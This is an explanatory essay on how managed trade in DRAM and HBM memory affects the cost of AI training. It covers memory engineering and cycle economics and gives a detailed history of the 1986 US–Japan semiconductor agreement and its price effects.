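# Managed trade in memory chips and who can afford frontier AI training

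## Memory chips in AI computing and the ways governments manage their trade

Memory chips hold the data that a computer's processor is working on. The most important kind is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones, laptops and servers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together held more than 95% of the DRAM market in 2024. Governments have repeatedly intervened in this trade. The US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986 set minimum prices for Japanese exports, the United States and others later put duties on Korean chips, and since 2024 the United States has restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI processors use. Economists use the term managed trade when governments set or steer prices, quantities or market shares instead of only adjusting ordinary tariffs.

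Memory is now among the most expensive parts of the machines that train AI. Companies that buy or rent these machines pay for memory even if they never deal with a memory maker, so a trade dispute over chips can affect the cost of a training run. The size of the effect depends on engineering, the unusual economics of the memory industry, and which trade measure a government chooses.

### DRAM and HBM

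A DRAM chip is a grid of cells. Each cell has one transistor and one capacitor and stores one bit as a tiny electrical charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh its cells as often as every 32 milliseconds, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) places DRAM between the memory built into the processor, which is faster but costs about a hundred times as much per byte, and flash storage, which is cheap but too slow for many tasks.

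Most server DRAM comes on modules that plug into the circuit board, and the current standard for these is DDR5. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses much the same memory cells in a different arrangement. The maker stacks eight, twelve or more dies (single chips cut from a silicon wafer), connects them with vertical wires, and mounts the stack in the same package as an accelerator, a processor built for AI work such as one of Nvidia's GPUs. The short distance allows a very wide connection. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives approximate speeds of 51 gigabytes per second for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 module and 1,638 for a 48-gigabyte stack of HBM4, the newest generation. The HBM4 stack is about 32 times as fast, and Nvidia's Rubin GPU carries eight of them.

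### What training asks of memory

Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The parameters must be stored where the processor can reach them quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

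Training takes several times more memory than storing the parameters alone, because the machine also stores a correction for every parameter, running averages of past corrections, and a more precise copy of the parameters. A common method uses 16 bytes per parameter in total. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size needs 2.8 terabytes, or at least eight accelerators with 384 gigabytes of HBM each, before counting any intermediate results. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 42 of these accelerators.

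Bandwidth decides how much of the machine does useful work. Engineers use a simple bound, the roofline model. If an accelerator can perform at most $P$ operations per second, its memory delivers $B$ bytes per second, and the task performs $I$ operations on each byte it fetches, then the speed cannot exceed

$$\min(P,\; B \times I).$$

An accelerator with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth must perform 500 operations on each byte to run at its peak. A task that performs only 100 operations per byte runs at a fifth of the peak, so four-fifths of the computing capacity the owner paid for goes unused.

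Memory bandwidth matters a lot for some parts of a training run and less for others. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, liken training to the stage in which a finished model reads a prompt. The machine handles all the text in parallel and reuses the data it fetches, so its speed often depends on how fast it can do arithmetic. Memory is the limit when a model writes an answer one word-piece at a time. Modern training includes a good deal of this writing too, since in reinforcement learning the model produces long answers and learns from their scores.

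Memory bandwidth is falling further behind computing speed. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron said that accelerator computing speed grows about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). At those rates, computing speed grows about ninefold over four years and bandwidth less than fourfold, so a processor must perform more than twice as many operations per byte to stay busy. Micron sells HBM and has an interest in stressing this gap, but Ma and Patterson, whose employer is a large buyer, find the same trend in Nvidia's GPUs, where computing speed rose 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold from 2012 to 2022.

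HBM is also a common point of failure. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports that Micron, citing Meta's data, attributed roughly 17% of the unplanned interruptions in Llama 3's training to HBM faults.

AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, roughly eight to ten times as much as a traditional server according to Fortune (2026). AI data centres therefore compete with phone and PC makers both for memory modules and for the factory space that HBM takes up.

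### Why one bit of HBM displaces three bits of DDR5

DRAM makers print their chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and a factory (a "fab") can process only a limited number of wafers a month. HBM and DDR5 share most of the manufacturing process, so a maker can use the same wafers for either. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that one bit of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5. He expected this ratio to rise with each generation.

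Part of the reason is the size of the die. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, blocks of cells that can work in parallel, where a DDR5 die has 32. A Micron engineer explained in Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026) that running that many banks at once takes extra area for data paths, power delivery and the vertical wires. The rest of the reason is waste, because a stack works only if all its layers do. If each of twelve layers bonds correctly 98% of the time, only 78% of the stacks work.

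Most published versions of the threefold figure trace back to Micron, which benefits when customers accept that HBM must be expensive. Patel and colleagues, who are outside the company, estimate that an HBM die has twice the area of a standard die of the same capacity, before any stacking losses. Two is therefore a reasonable lower bound, and three is plausible once those losses are included. By June 2026, Micron's figure had risen above three, according to S&P Global (2026).

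Suppose a maker processes 100 wafers a month, each yielding one unit of DDR5, and switches ten of them to HBM. DDR5 supply falls by 10 units and HBM supply rises by 3.3, so total memory supply falls by 6.7 units even though the maker processes as many wafers as before. Ke (2026), in *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*, cites a projection that AI would take about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. If all of those wafers went to HBM, they would yield less than 8% of the world's DRAM bits.

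Makers accept HBM's greater use of wafer area because it brings in more revenue. Tom's Hardware put its price in August 2026 at about five times that of DDR5 per bit. Since HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit, that works out to about 1.7 times the revenue per wafer, less the extra cost of stacking. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that all three makers acknowledge strategies that favour HBM. The two prices are also linked. If DDR5 rose by two-thirds while HBM's price stayed the same, a wafer of either would bring in the same revenue, and HBM buyers would have to pay more to keep their share of production. A shortage of one product therefore spreads to the other, and a trade measure aimed at only one can affect both.

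### Why memory prices swing so widely

A memory fab costs billions of dollars before it makes any chips, and Micron alone planned to spend about $20 billion on plant and equipment in its 2026 fiscal year. Once the fab is built, each additional wafer costs little, so a maker does best to run at full capacity as long as the price covers materials and power, even if it falls far short of covering the cost of the building.

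Chipmakers are also under pressure to keep production lines running because unit costs fall with experience. Many chips from a new line fail, and the cost of each chip falls as engineers find and fix the faults. Economists call this learning by doing. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimate that unit cost falls by around 22% each time cumulative output doubles, in line with what the industry has long assumed. Their data cover contract chip manufacturers from 2004 to 2019, so the figure is only a rough guide for DRAM.

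Learning by doing also matters for trade law. If the cost of making a chip falls 22% with each doubling of cumulative output, a chip that costs $20 at first costs $15.60 after one doubling, $12.20 after two, $9.50 after three and $7.40 after four. A maker who expects this may charge $10 from the first day to win the volume that lowers the cost. To an economist this can be a sensible investment, but trade law defines dumping as selling exports below the home price or below a constructed cost plus profit, and a $10 export can count as dumping until cumulative output has grown eightfold. Goldberg and colleagues also find that learning spills over between firms and across borders, which weakens any one firm's claim to an advantage from starting early.

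Standardization leaves memory chip makers without the protection from price competition that other industries have. Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, describes DRAM as the commodity product of the chip business, with one maker's chip an almost perfect substitute for another's. Large buyers test each supplier's chips before using them, which makes switching slower and more expensive, but approved suppliers still compete mainly on price.

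New fabs also take years to add supply. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives at least two years to build and equip one. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* gives three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output. Micron's schedule for some sites fits the longer estimate. It planned to break ground on a New York plant in early 2026 and supply chips from there starting in 2030.

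A small model shows what these facts do to prices. Let $K$ be the industry's capacity, $D$ the amount that buyers would want at a normal price $P_0$, and $\varepsilon$ the strength of their reaction to price. With output stuck at $K$, the price that clears the market is

$$P = P_0 \left(\frac{D}{K}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}.$$

Buyers of memory respond weakly to price. TechInsights points out that phones and PCs already ship with about the least memory their users will accept, and that an AI server with less memory is a worse server. We therefore assume a price elasticity of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, meaning that a 10% rise in price cuts purchases by about 1%. We also assume that capacity is 100 units, the normal price is $10, and a unit costs $3 to make, or $8 including the plant.

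If demand slips to 95, the price falls to about $6. Every maker now loses $2 a unit, and every maker keeps producing, because each unit still brings in $3 more than it costs to run off the line. If demand rises to 105 instead, the price goes to about $16 and the profit per unit from $2 to $8. A 5% change in demand has moved the price by 40% in one direction and by more than 60% in the other. (With buyers twice as responsive, the same changes would move it by 23% and 28%.)

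At $16 all the makers order new fabs, which open together some years later. Say that capacity is then 120 and demand has grown to 110. The price drops to about $4.20, investment stops, and demand slowly catches up until the next shortage. In practice, buyers also exaggerate the cycle by hoarding chips when they expect a shortage and running down their stocks when they expect a glut. In the first quarter of 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025). Conditions were back to normal by 2024, and by November 2025 DRAM was in major shortage.

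It is unclear whether HBM will make the memory market less cyclical. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that it is already doing so, because most HBM is not a commodity. Makers sell HBM against firm orders, which should limit how much surplus capacity they build. But HBM is made in the same fabs as other DRAM, and a fall in AI spending would free enough capacity to make three bits of DDR5 for every bit of HBM no longer needed.

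### Contract and spot prices

DRAM prices vary by sales channel. Large equipment makers buy directly from chipmakers at a contract price agreed for a period. Smaller customers buy from authorized distributors. Brokers and traders deal in the spot market, where chips are sold for immediate delivery, often without the maker's warranty. Flamm reports an industry estimate that, in early 1989, contracts accounted for 70% of sales and the other two channels for 15% each.

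Those proportions help explain why spot prices can jump while contract prices barely move. Suppose 70 of the 100 units in the example above are already under contract, and demand again rises by five. If the contract buyers take only their agreed amounts, the other customers want 35 units, but only 30 are available. The shortage is 5% of the whole market and 17% of the supply still for sale. Spot prices signal shortages early but exaggerate them, so a study that measures a trade policy by spot prices alone will tend to overstate its effect on large buyers.

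HBM is even further from a spot market. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026, and it was negotiating multiyear contracts with specific commitments. Long-term supply agreements like these reserve some of a maker's output for one buyer, often in exchange for prepayment. They protect buyers who can afford them and leave less for everyone else.

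### The instruments of managed trade, and who collects the money

Governments can raise the price of an imported chip in several ways that look alike to the buyer. Suppose an importing country buys 100 units at $10 each, and a policy raises the price to $12.50. If demand is as unresponsive as before, purchases fall only to about 98 units, and buyers pay roughly $245 extra. This extra money, which economists call the rent, goes to the importing country's treasury under a tariff and to the foreign chipmaker under a price floor.

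| Instrument | What it does | Who collects the rent |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | The importing country taxes chips at the border. In the United States, Section 232 allows this on national-security grounds and Section 301 allows it as retaliation for unfair foreign practices. | The importing treasury |
| Antidumping duty | The importing country taxes chips that it finds were dumped, at a rate based on the gap between the export price and the "fair" one. | The importing treasury |
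| Countervailing duty | The importing country taxes chips to offset a subsidy from the exporter's government. | The importing treasury |
| Price floor | Foreign makers agree not to sell below a set price, such as the company-by-company "fair market values" of 1986. | The foreign producer |
| Voluntary export restraint | The exporting country limits its own shipments, usually under threat of something worse. | The foreign producer, or whoever holds the export licences |
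| Market-share target | A country undertakes to buy a certain share of its chips from foreign suppliers. | The suppliers who gain the sales |
| Export ban | The exporting country forbids sales to certain buyers. | Nobody, or a rival supplier |

The right-hand column is a starting point, because some of the rent can go to others. A price floor on exports leaves chips cheaper in the exporter's home market, so a trader can buy them there, resell them abroad and keep part of the difference. Flamm records that Japanese home prices fell below export prices after 1986. Under a tariff, the foreign maker may cut its own price to keep the customer, in which case pass-through is incomplete and the maker pays part of the tax. This is more likely in a glut, when the maker has chips to spare, than in a shortage, when it can sell them to someone else.

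The state of the market matters even more for an export ban. In a shortage, a maker barred from selling HBM to one country can sell the same stacks to another at nearly the same price, so the ban costs it little. In a glut, it loses the sale. In either case, the banned buyer must go without, pay a smuggler, or turn to a domestic supplier with slower memory and one fewer competitor.

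## The 1986 US–Japan agreement: what it required and how it was enforced

The 1986 agreement grew out of a collapse in memory prices. American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell 8% in 1985 while chip factories kept running. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, puts the price of a 64K DRAM (about 64,000 bits) at roughly $3.00 in early 1984 and $0.75 by mid-1985. The newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. American firms that sold chips on the open market went from a pretax profit of 14% of sales to a loss of almost 10%. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM and Mostek closed, leaving Texas Instruments and Micron as the only American firms that sold DRAM to others.

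Japanese makers' share of the world DRAM market had meanwhile grown from less than 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986. They had invested about 28% of sales, against 16% for their American rivals, and many had close ties to banks that could support them through a bad year. They too lost money and laid off workers in the slump. US government staff estimated that weak demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue in 1985, and that lost market share caused the other quarter.

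### Four complaints in six months

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chipmakers' trade group, acted first, filing a Section 301 petition with the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade negotiator, on 14 June 1985. Its main evidence was that American firms had 83% of chip sales in the United States and 55% in Europe but only 11% in Japan, where their share had stayed near 10% for a decade even though Japan had removed its formal quotas in 1975.

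Economists in the administration thought the case was weak. The petition identified no current Japanese policy that blocked imports. Large Japanese electronics firms made many of their own chips, as IBM did, and without those chips, foreign firms had nearly 20% of the Japanese market by the SIA's own figures. The SIA dropped a draft demand for import limits because IBM and other members that bought a lot of chips objected.

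Micron did not belong to the SIA at the time, so it was free to ask for duties. Ten days after the SIA petition, it filed a dumping complaint against Japanese 64K DRAMs. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed one against Japanese EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. In December the US Commerce Department opened a case on 256K and larger DRAMs without waiting for a company to complain. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce official who proposed this, said "shock treatment" was needed to get leverage in negotiations.

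In a US dumping case, the Commerce Department calculates the margin, the percentage by which the "fair" price exceeds the price charged in the United States, and the US International Trade Commission (USITC) decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. In the 64K case, the USITC report lists final margins of 11.87% for Hitachi, 13.43% for Mitsubishi, 22.76% for NEC and 35.34% for Oki, with an average of 20.75%. For 256K and larger chips, Commerce announced preliminary margins of 19.8% to 108.72%, with an average of 39.68%. For EPROMs they were as high as 188%.

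The commissioners found injury in the 64K case by four votes to two. The two dissenters saw an ordinary downturn. One of them, Anne Brunsdale, pointed out that Japan's share of American DRAM consumption had fallen from 29.3% in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985. She added that the 64K chip had earned American and Japanese makers $165 million in gross profit over the three years, despite losses in the last year. The import figures rule out a surge of imports into the United States as the cause of the collapse. They are weaker evidence that Japanese production did no harm, because DRAM sells in a world market and extra Japanese output lowers the price American makers get even if none of it reaches the United States.

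### How Commerce calculated a fair price

Micron's petition argued that Japanese makers were dumping 64K chips because their prices did not cover their full costs. Micron did not accuse them of meeting the law's other test for dumping, which was selling for less abroad than at home. *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* (Flamm, 1993) points out that Micron accepted in its petition that the chips might sell for slightly more in the United States than in Japan.

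Commerce first compared the maker's prices in Japan with the maker's costs. If more than 10% of the home sales were below cost, it excluded the below-cost ones and used the rest. This step alone can create a dumping margin. Suppose a chip costs $1.00 to make, and the maker sells half its output at $0.70 and half at $1.10 in both countries. The average price is $0.90 in each. Once Commerce excludes the $0.70 sales in Japan, the home price becomes $1.10 and the dumping margin is 22%.

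If less than 10% of home sales were above cost, Commerce ignored home prices and built a "constructed value" from the maker's accounts. The foreign market values (FMVs) of the 1986 agreement, often called fair market values, rested on the same idea. Let $M$ be the cost of manufacturing one working chip and $G$ the chip's share of selling, interest, administrative and general research expenses. Then, roughly,

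$$\text{FMV} = 1.08 \times \big(M + \max(G,\; 0.10\,M)\big).$$

Flamm calls the fixed 8% allowance for profit completely arbitrary. The accounting rules attached to the agreement, reproduced in GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), set the 10% minimum for general expenses. They also require a maker to include the cost of idle production lines in the cost of the chips it produces.

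That last requirement matters most in a slump. In the earlier example, a chip costs $3 to make, plus $5 in plant costs when the factory is full. With general expenses at the minimum, the FMV is about $9.50. If the factory runs half empty, the plant cost per chip doubles to $10 and the FMV rises to about $15.40. The legal minimum price therefore rises when demand and market prices are falling.

FMVs also lagged behind actual costs. Makers reported their costs quarterly, but a new chip's cost falls quickly as cumulative output grows, so a floor based on last quarter's costs was too high for a maker whose costs were still falling. Each company had its own FMV so that low-cost producers could keep charging less, but this did not remove the lag.

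### Why selling below cost need not be predatory

Predation means selling at a loss to drive rivals out and then raising prices to recover the loss. The dumping test does not depend on whether a maker intends to do this or could succeed. A maker can fail it for two ordinary reasons.

One is a glut, when makers go on selling below average cost because stopping would lose them more. The other is learning by doing. Flamm uses the term "forward pricing" for selling below the current cost of making one more chip because production today lowers costs tomorrow. Suppose that cost is $c_1$, that the maker plans to produce $q_2$ chips next year, and that each extra chip made now cuts next year's unit cost by $b$. The true cost of the extra chip is then

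$$c_1 - b\,q_2.$$

Say $c_1$ is $10 and the maker plans 10 million chips next year. If making another 1,000 chips now lowers next year's unit cost by 0.03 cents, it saves $3,000 next year, or $3 for each extra chip. So the true cost of each extra chip is $7, and a maker in a competitive market would be willing to sell it for $8, although its accounts show a cost of $10.

The maker in this example takes its rivals' output as given and isn't trying to change it, which makes the legal test hard to repair. Economists would usually treat a price below the cost of making one more unit as a warning sign of predation, but in an industry where costs fall with production experience, even that test would flag innocent firms. Flamm does not decide whether the Japanese makers were predators in the 1980s, but he notes that theorists consider fast-growing, high-technology industries a likely place for predation.

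The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, told the USITC in its *Posthearing Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (1986) that predatory pricing in the American DRAM market was unlikely. A year later, when Oki challenged the 64K finding in court, the FTC argued in its *Brief by the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* (1987) that Commerce should have asked whether below-cost sales were normal business practice before discarding Japanese prices. The 64K chip was going out of date. American consumption of it fell by a quarter in 1985, while consumption of the 256K chip rose from 17 million to 75 million.

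Micron's own petition supports the FTC's reading. Micron said that each 64K chip cost the Japanese makers at least $1.25, that they were still charging about $2.30 in October 1984, and that they dropped to $0.90 after Micron cut its price that month. That looks more like a price war in a falling market than a plan to take over the market, although Japanese makers' heavy investment had helped create the surplus.

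### What the agreement required

The dumping cases put Japan under pressure to settle. Without a deal by the end of July 1986, the US Commerce Department would issue its final findings on EPROMs and 256K chips, and large duties would probably follow. In May, the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if Japan did not agree to open its chip market.

Almost everyone else wanted a settlement too. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, explains that duties would have made chips more expensive in the United States than elsewhere, which American computer makers feared. American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips in other countries. Japanese makers preferred to restrain their exports and keep the higher price themselves rather than have the US Treasury collect a duty. Only Micron stood to gain from the duties.

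Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) offered a price floor only for exports to the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose representatives often sat in the next room during the talks, insisted on a worldwide end to dumping. The negotiators finished shortly before midnight on 30 July, and the two governments signed on 2 September.

The agreement ran for five years and dealt with three markets:

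- **The United States.** Commerce suspended the EPROM and 256K cases, and in return the Japanese makers agreed not to sell below the FMVs that Commerce calculated for each company every quarter. MITI would monitor costs and export prices for a list of other chips, and Japan promised to "take appropriate actions" to prevent sales below fair value.
- **Other countries.** Japan would "monitor, as appropriate" the costs and prices of chips that its firms exported. The text mentions the need to prevent dumping in these markets but does not oblige Japan to do anything about it. The US government nevertheless believed that Japan had promised to stop it.
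- **Japan.** The government would "impress upon" Japanese firms the need to use the growing opportunities for foreign suppliers, and would set up an organization to help foreign chipmakers sell. The published text set no target.

The target was in a secret side letter, in which Japan recognized the US industry's "expectation" that foreign companies' share would grow to "at least slightly above 20 percent" within five years. Japan considered that this "can be realized" and welcomed it. The letter added that the result would depend on competition and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments.

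Each side could interpret the letter as it wished. In Tokyo in May, USTR Clayton Yeutter had asked for 20%, and Washington treated the figure as a commitment, while Japan denied having guaranteed anything. Keeping the letter secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market, but it also prevented the United States from publishing the text on which it based its claim. The USTR's office withheld the letter even from other US agencies.

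The United States also kept a way to enforce the deal, because Reagan (1986) suspended the Section 301 case only as long as Japan fulfilled the agreement's "objectives and commitments."

### MITI's licences and output guidance

MITI had promised to control chip prices, but it had no legal power to tell a company what to charge or how much to make. It did control export licences, which Japan used to enforce the Cold War limits on selling technology to communist countries. From November 1986, according to GATT's *Japan* (1988), MITI also used the licence applications to check chip prices. In January 1987 it began requiring licences for shipments worth more than ¥50,000 (a few hundred dollars), down from ¥1 million. Applications almost doubled, and some took several months to process.

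MITI warned companies when it found their export prices "extremely below costs". Japan said that these warnings were not binding, that no firm lost a licence over its prices, and that licensing delays came from the volume of applications and from incomplete forms. Irwin, however, writes that delays could "unexpectedly arise" for firms that did not cooperate. Both accounts can be true, since a firm waiting months for a licence had reason to avoid annoying the ministry that issued it.

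MITI also tried to raise prices by reducing output. It published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and expected makers to adjust their production to match. In February 1987 it recommended a 10% production cut. Irwin calls the result an export restraint with a price target. Such a policy is hard to run because MITI had to choose the cut without knowing how strongly buyers would respond to price. Japanese makers had about three-quarters of the world DRAM market, so a 10% cut by all of them would remove about 7.5% of supply. In the price model above, where buyers barely respond to price, that would more than double the price. If buyers were five times as responsive, it would raise the price by only about 17%.

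The SIA accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages", while Micron complained that the cut was too small. But a government can hardly make dozens of sales offices charge more for a commodity unless they sell less of it. Prestowitz, who had championed the industry's case, admitted that the United States was in effect asking for "a government-led cartel". In a similar episode in 1982, Commerce warned MITI that it was watching chip prices, and Japanese firms reduced their exports. Within months the US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into whether they had colluded to raise American prices.

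### Leakage and the 1987 tariffs

Commerce used old cost data to set the first FMVs in August 1986, and they nearly doubled the American price of a 256K chip by late September. Commerce lowered them the next quarter after buyers protested. Prices elsewhere stayed low, and traders began to exploit the difference. Irwin repeats stories of dealers who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car's trunk supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip was worth about $50,000 a trip.

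Motorola found a quieter way around the price floor by arranging to buy unpackaged chips from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States outside the FMVs. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, another American company, was reportedly among the firms least willing to cut output or respect its floor price.

In October the SIA complained that dumping continued in other countries and asked for retaliation. The foreign share of the Japanese market had risen only from 8.5% before the agreement to 8.6% in the second half of 1986. In January 1987 the administration gave Japan 60 days to show that it was complying. In March the Central Intelligence Agency lured Oki sales agents in Hong Kong into selling DRAMs below their FMV, and US officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The invoices proved that some sales below FMV continued, but not how many. Six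 months was very little time for Japanese manufacturers to change suppliers, and the agreement had called for "gradual and steady" progress on market share over five years.

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market access. It chose goods that were made by the big Japanese chip producers and that, except for laptops, American buyers could easily replace. It did not tax the chips themselves, which would have raised costs for American computer makers.

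The tariffs strengthened MITI. Japanese firms followed its guidance more closely afterwards, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. The United States lifted $51 million of the sanctions in June and the remaining $84 million of the dumping portion in November, when it found that Japan was complying in third countries. Demand for computers was also recovering by then, so MITI was not the only cause of higher prices abroad. The market-access tariffs stayed in place until the two governments revised the agreement in 1991.

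### The GATT ruling

The European Economic Community had objected to the agreement from the start. European computer makers would pay more for Japanese chips because of a deal between two other governments, and the Community suspected that American chipmakers would get privileged access to Japan. It complained to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed world trade, and GATT set up a panel in April 1987. *GATT Panel to Look Into U.S.-Japan Chips Agreement* (Raghavan, 1987) reported that Japan protested there in the same week against the coming American tariffs.

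In its March 1988 report, the panel found that Japan's control of export prices to third countries broke Article XI of GATT, which forbids governments to restrict exports by means other than duties and similar charges. Japan had argued that its requests to companies were not legally binding, but the panel still found a violation. Deputy USTR Michael Smith, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling*, said the key finding was that the measures "in their totality" were inconsistent with GATT. The panel did not find that the market-access provisions discriminated against Europe.

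The ruling left countries free to act against dumping in their own markets. When the GATT Council adopted it in May 1988, Australia took it to mean that chips dumped in Australia were a matter for Australia, not for Japan or the United States (SUNS, 1988). Japan had already separated its price checks from its export licences in November 1987, and in March 1989 it told the Council that it would collect third-country prices only after the chips had left Japan, according to *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989). MITI could no longer hold up a shipment while it checked the price. The Community had not objected to price floors as such, and in 1989 it concluded its own agreement with Japan on minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

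## What the 1986 agreement did to prices, chipmakers and computer makers

Memory chips had become cheaper almost without interruption for about twenty years. In 1987 and 1988, soon after the agreement took effect, their prices rose and stayed up, which Flamm says had never happened before in the industry's recorded history. American computer makers blamed the agreement, while American chipmakers blamed a surge in demand. Both contributed, and the evidence allows a rough estimate of each one's share.

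### Memory prices from 1986 to 1989

A 256K DRAM cost American buyers about $2.20 at the end of 1986, after the near-doubling under the first price floors had eased. By the end of 1988 it cost $3.50, according to Irwin, a rise of 59%. A chip of that age would normally have become cheaper. In a defence of the agreement printed by Tech Monitor during the shortage, the SIA, the chipmakers' trade group, wrote that customers expected prices to fall by 25% a year. At that rate the chip would have cost about $1.24 at the end of 1988.

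Prices rose much more for some buyers than for others. Flamm collected the weekly prices advertised by one of the largest American memory retailers and found that the price of a 256K chip quadrupled between early 1987 and early 1988. Over the same period, the US contract price that the market research firm Dataquest reported for large buyers rose by only 60%.

Flamm doubted the published figures. The official US index of memory prices fell by only 13% a year from 1981 to 1986, which was far too little, probably because statisticians seldom updated the sample of chips. Dataquest based its figures on a survey of 80 to 90 American companies and a good deal of its analysts' judgement. Flamm therefore built an index from about 380 contracts that a few European and North American equipment makers signed between 1985 and 1989.

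Few of these contracts were for quite the same thing. One might cover 5,000 chips for delivery now, another several million faster chips starting in four months. Flamm estimated how much the size of the order, the casing, the seller's nationality, the buyer's region and the wait before delivery each changed the price. He then restated every price as if the order were for 100,000 chips in a standard plastic case, delivered at once. To combine chips of different speeds he used a Fisher index. If $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the prices and quantities of each type of chip at the start, and $p_1$ and $q_1$ those at the end, the index is

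$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum p_1 q_0}{\sum p_0 q_0} \times \frac{\sum p_1 q_1}{\sum p_0 q_1}}.$$

The first fraction measures the price change for the mix of chips that customers bought at the start, and the second for the mix they bought at the end. A switch to faster, dearer chips therefore does not look like a price rise. Flamm's results for large buyers, measured from the first quarter of one year to the first quarter of the next, were:

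| Chip | Buyers | 1986–87 | 1987–88 | 1988–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | American | +14% | +14% | +59% |
| 64K | European | +47% | +18% | +75% |
| 256K | American | +15% | +18% | +40% |
| 256K | European | +20% | +33% | +56% |
| 1M | American | no data | no data | 0% |
| 1M | European | no data | +10% | +4% |

For American buyers, the price of the 256K chip rose 90% in three years, and the price of the outdated 64K chip doubled. The price of the new 1M chip (about a million bits) stayed flat, which was also unusual because a new chip's price ordinarily falls fast. These increases look larger because they are measured from early 1986, close to the bottom of the slump. By Flamm's annual figures, a 256K chip in 1988 cost 56% more than in 1986 but only 8% more than in 1985. The American figures are also less certain than the European ones, because 79 of the 85 contracts that Flamm used to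 estimate the adjustments for 256K chips were with European customers.

The contracts give one sign that the floors steadied prices. Chips for later delivery cost less than chips for immediate delivery, to compensate buyers for the risk that the market price would fall before delivery. The discount per month of waiting was about 6.7% on 64K chips, 3.6% on 256K chips and 1.1% on 1M chips. Flamm thinks the discount shrank because buyers and sellers expected smaller price swings with each generation, as they would with a floor under prices. Shortages could also explain it, because the newer chips sold mostly in shortage years, when buyers had less reason to fear a drop.

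### Why the same chip cost more in some countries

DRAMs are small, valuable and cheap to ship, so traders normally close a price gap between two countries by moving chips from one to the other. Before the agreement, regional price differences were insignificant. Afterwards they persisted because the Japanese government made that trade difficult. Besides the export licences, MITI required foreign buyers to register with it and required a certificate from the original maker for each export sale. These two rules hampered traders who bought from Japanese wholesalers and resold abroad. MITI also gave makers informal guidelines on how much to send to each region.

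Japanese makers had 80 to 90% of world DRAM sales by then, so controls on their exports in effect set a minimum price almost everywhere outside Japan. Chips were cheaper in Japan, where no minimum applied.

The size of the price gap between America and Europe is uncertain. Dataquest reported much higher European prices for 256K chips from mid-1988, but in Flamm's contract data the difference was about 2% and not statistically significant. The change was clearer for 64K chips, for which European customers paid almost 20% less than Americans before the agreement and almost 20% more by early 1989.

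The gap in memory prices between Japan and everyone else mattered more for competition in computers. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) argues that the price floor gave Japanese chip users an advantage by raising their foreign rivals' costs. American computer makers paid the export price for memory, while their Japanese competitors paid the lower domestic price.

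### How much of the rise the agreement caused

The SIA defended the agreement by arguing that ending it in 1988 would not have added a single chip to the supply. The lines making 1M chips that year dated from 1985 and 1986, when memory makers were losing billions of dollars and had little reason to build more. The SIA also pointed out that shortages had occurred in 1975, 1980 and 1984, before there were any price floors, and that some of the demand was "phantom" because worried customers placed the same order with two or three suppliers. Market prices in 1988 were well above the floors, so the floors were not holding them up.

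American investment figures partly support this. US chipmakers, which were not under MITI's guidance, cut spending on new plant and equipment by about a third, from $2.8 billion in 1985 to $1.9 billion in 1987. The slump alone would have left the industry short of capacity when computer sales recovered. But the SIA's question was about 1988, and the agreement had its effect earlier, when MITI was telling Japanese makers to cut output. Irwin concludes that prices rose mainly because of the surge in demand and those cuts, which by then had also affected decisions about new capacity.

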